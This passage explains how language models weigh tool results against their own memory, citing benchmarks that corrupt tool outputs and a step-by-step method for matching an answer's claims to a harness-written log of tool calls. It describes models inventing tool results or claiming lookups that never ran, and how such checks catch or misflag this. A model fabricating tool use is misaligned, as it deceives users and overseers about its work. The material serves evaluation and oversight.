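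Newer tests plant errors in longer tasks. *When Tools Lie* (2026) corrupts at most one tool result in each mathematics problem, to test whether a model can detect and correct a single error. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) corrupts each calculator call with a probability of 0.15 and doesn't tell the model that the tool may be wrong. A problem with three calls has a 39% chance ($1 - 0.85^3$) of at least one bad result. The same paper includes chemistry tasks in which a tool may return a property value that is off by 0.5% to 3%. A parity check can't detect that error, and the model can't recompute the value, so it needs a second source.

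### When trusting the tool is right

If no check settles a disagreement, the better choice depends on how often each source is right. Let $p_t$ be the chance that the tool's result is right and $p_m$ the chance that the model's memory is right, for this kind of question. If their errors are independent and the two disagree, the odds that the tool is the right one are

$$\frac{P(\text{only tool right})}{P(\text{only memory right})} = \frac{p_t\,(1-p_m)}{p_m\,(1-p_t)}$$

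The ratio is above 1 whenever $p_t > p_m$, so the model should use the answer from the source that is right more often. If a calculator is right 99% of the time and the model 80%, the odds are 0.198 to 0.008, or about 25 to 1 for the calculator. If the model gets a famous fact right 99.9% of the time and a search is right 95% of the time, the odds are about 53 to 1 for memory.

By this rule, it was reasonable for the models in MemToC to favour the tool. Llama-3.1-8B knew the answer to only about 30% of the questions, so on average it should follow any tool that is right more often than that. It could do better only by distinguishing the questions it knows well from those it doesn't, and it rarely acted on that difference.

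The odds also determine whether a warning in the prompt is worthwhile. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to trust confident knowledge raised its score by 32 points when only memory was right and lowered it by 9 when only the tool was right. The instruction therefore helps overall if memory is right in more than 9 / (9 + 32), or 22%, of the cases where only one source is right. If the tool is right 99% of the time and memory 80%, memory is the right source in only 4% of these cases, so the instruction does harm. If the tool's accuracy drops to 90%, that share rises to 31% and the instruction helps.

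The formula fails when memory and the tool share their errors, as they may with popular misconceptions. For facts that change, a developer should estimate $p_m$ from recent questions. If a wrong answer would have serious consequences, a second independent source is usually worth checking, whether the odds favour memory or the tool.

### Matching claims to logged calls

To check whether a claimed lookup took place, a developer can compare the final answer with a log of tool calls. The harness must write the log, because the model can invent a result in its own text.

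1. **Record each call as it ran.** Save the tool's name, the inputs it received, the status, the raw result and the identifier that links the result to the call.
2. **List the claims in the answer.** Include statements about actions, such as "I searched for this", and values that could only have come from a tool.
3. **Find an earlier call for each claim.** If there is none, the claim of tool use is false, even if the value is correct.
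4. **Compare the inputs with the question.** In one of Gurram's experiments, the harness changed an input after the model had written the call, for example from London to Manchester. Where the changed call ran without an error, 71% of the answers were wrong, compared with 26% for the same tasks without the change.
5. **Compare the values with the result.** Allow for rounding, unit conversions and simple calculations such as averages. An empty, redacted or failed result can't support any value.
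6. **Read a sample of passed and flagged answers.** One of Gurram's safeguards withheld answers containing a number that appeared in no tool result. The model had been wrong on only 24% of the tasks it stopped, compared with 56% of all tasks, partly because the safeguard mistook list numbers and parts of dates for unsupported values.

An answer that matches the tool's result may still have come from memory. Questions where the tool's result differs from what the model remembers can show which source it relied on. For such questions, *ToolFailBench* (2026) stores both the value its tool returns and the value a model has probably memorised, then checks which one appears in the answer.

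A developer can run a similar test on saved conversations by restoring the text up to the tool's result, substituting a different plausible value, and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to the new value, the model relied on the result. If it stays the same, it probably came from memory or from earlier text in the conversation. The developer should also replay each conversation with the original result as a control.
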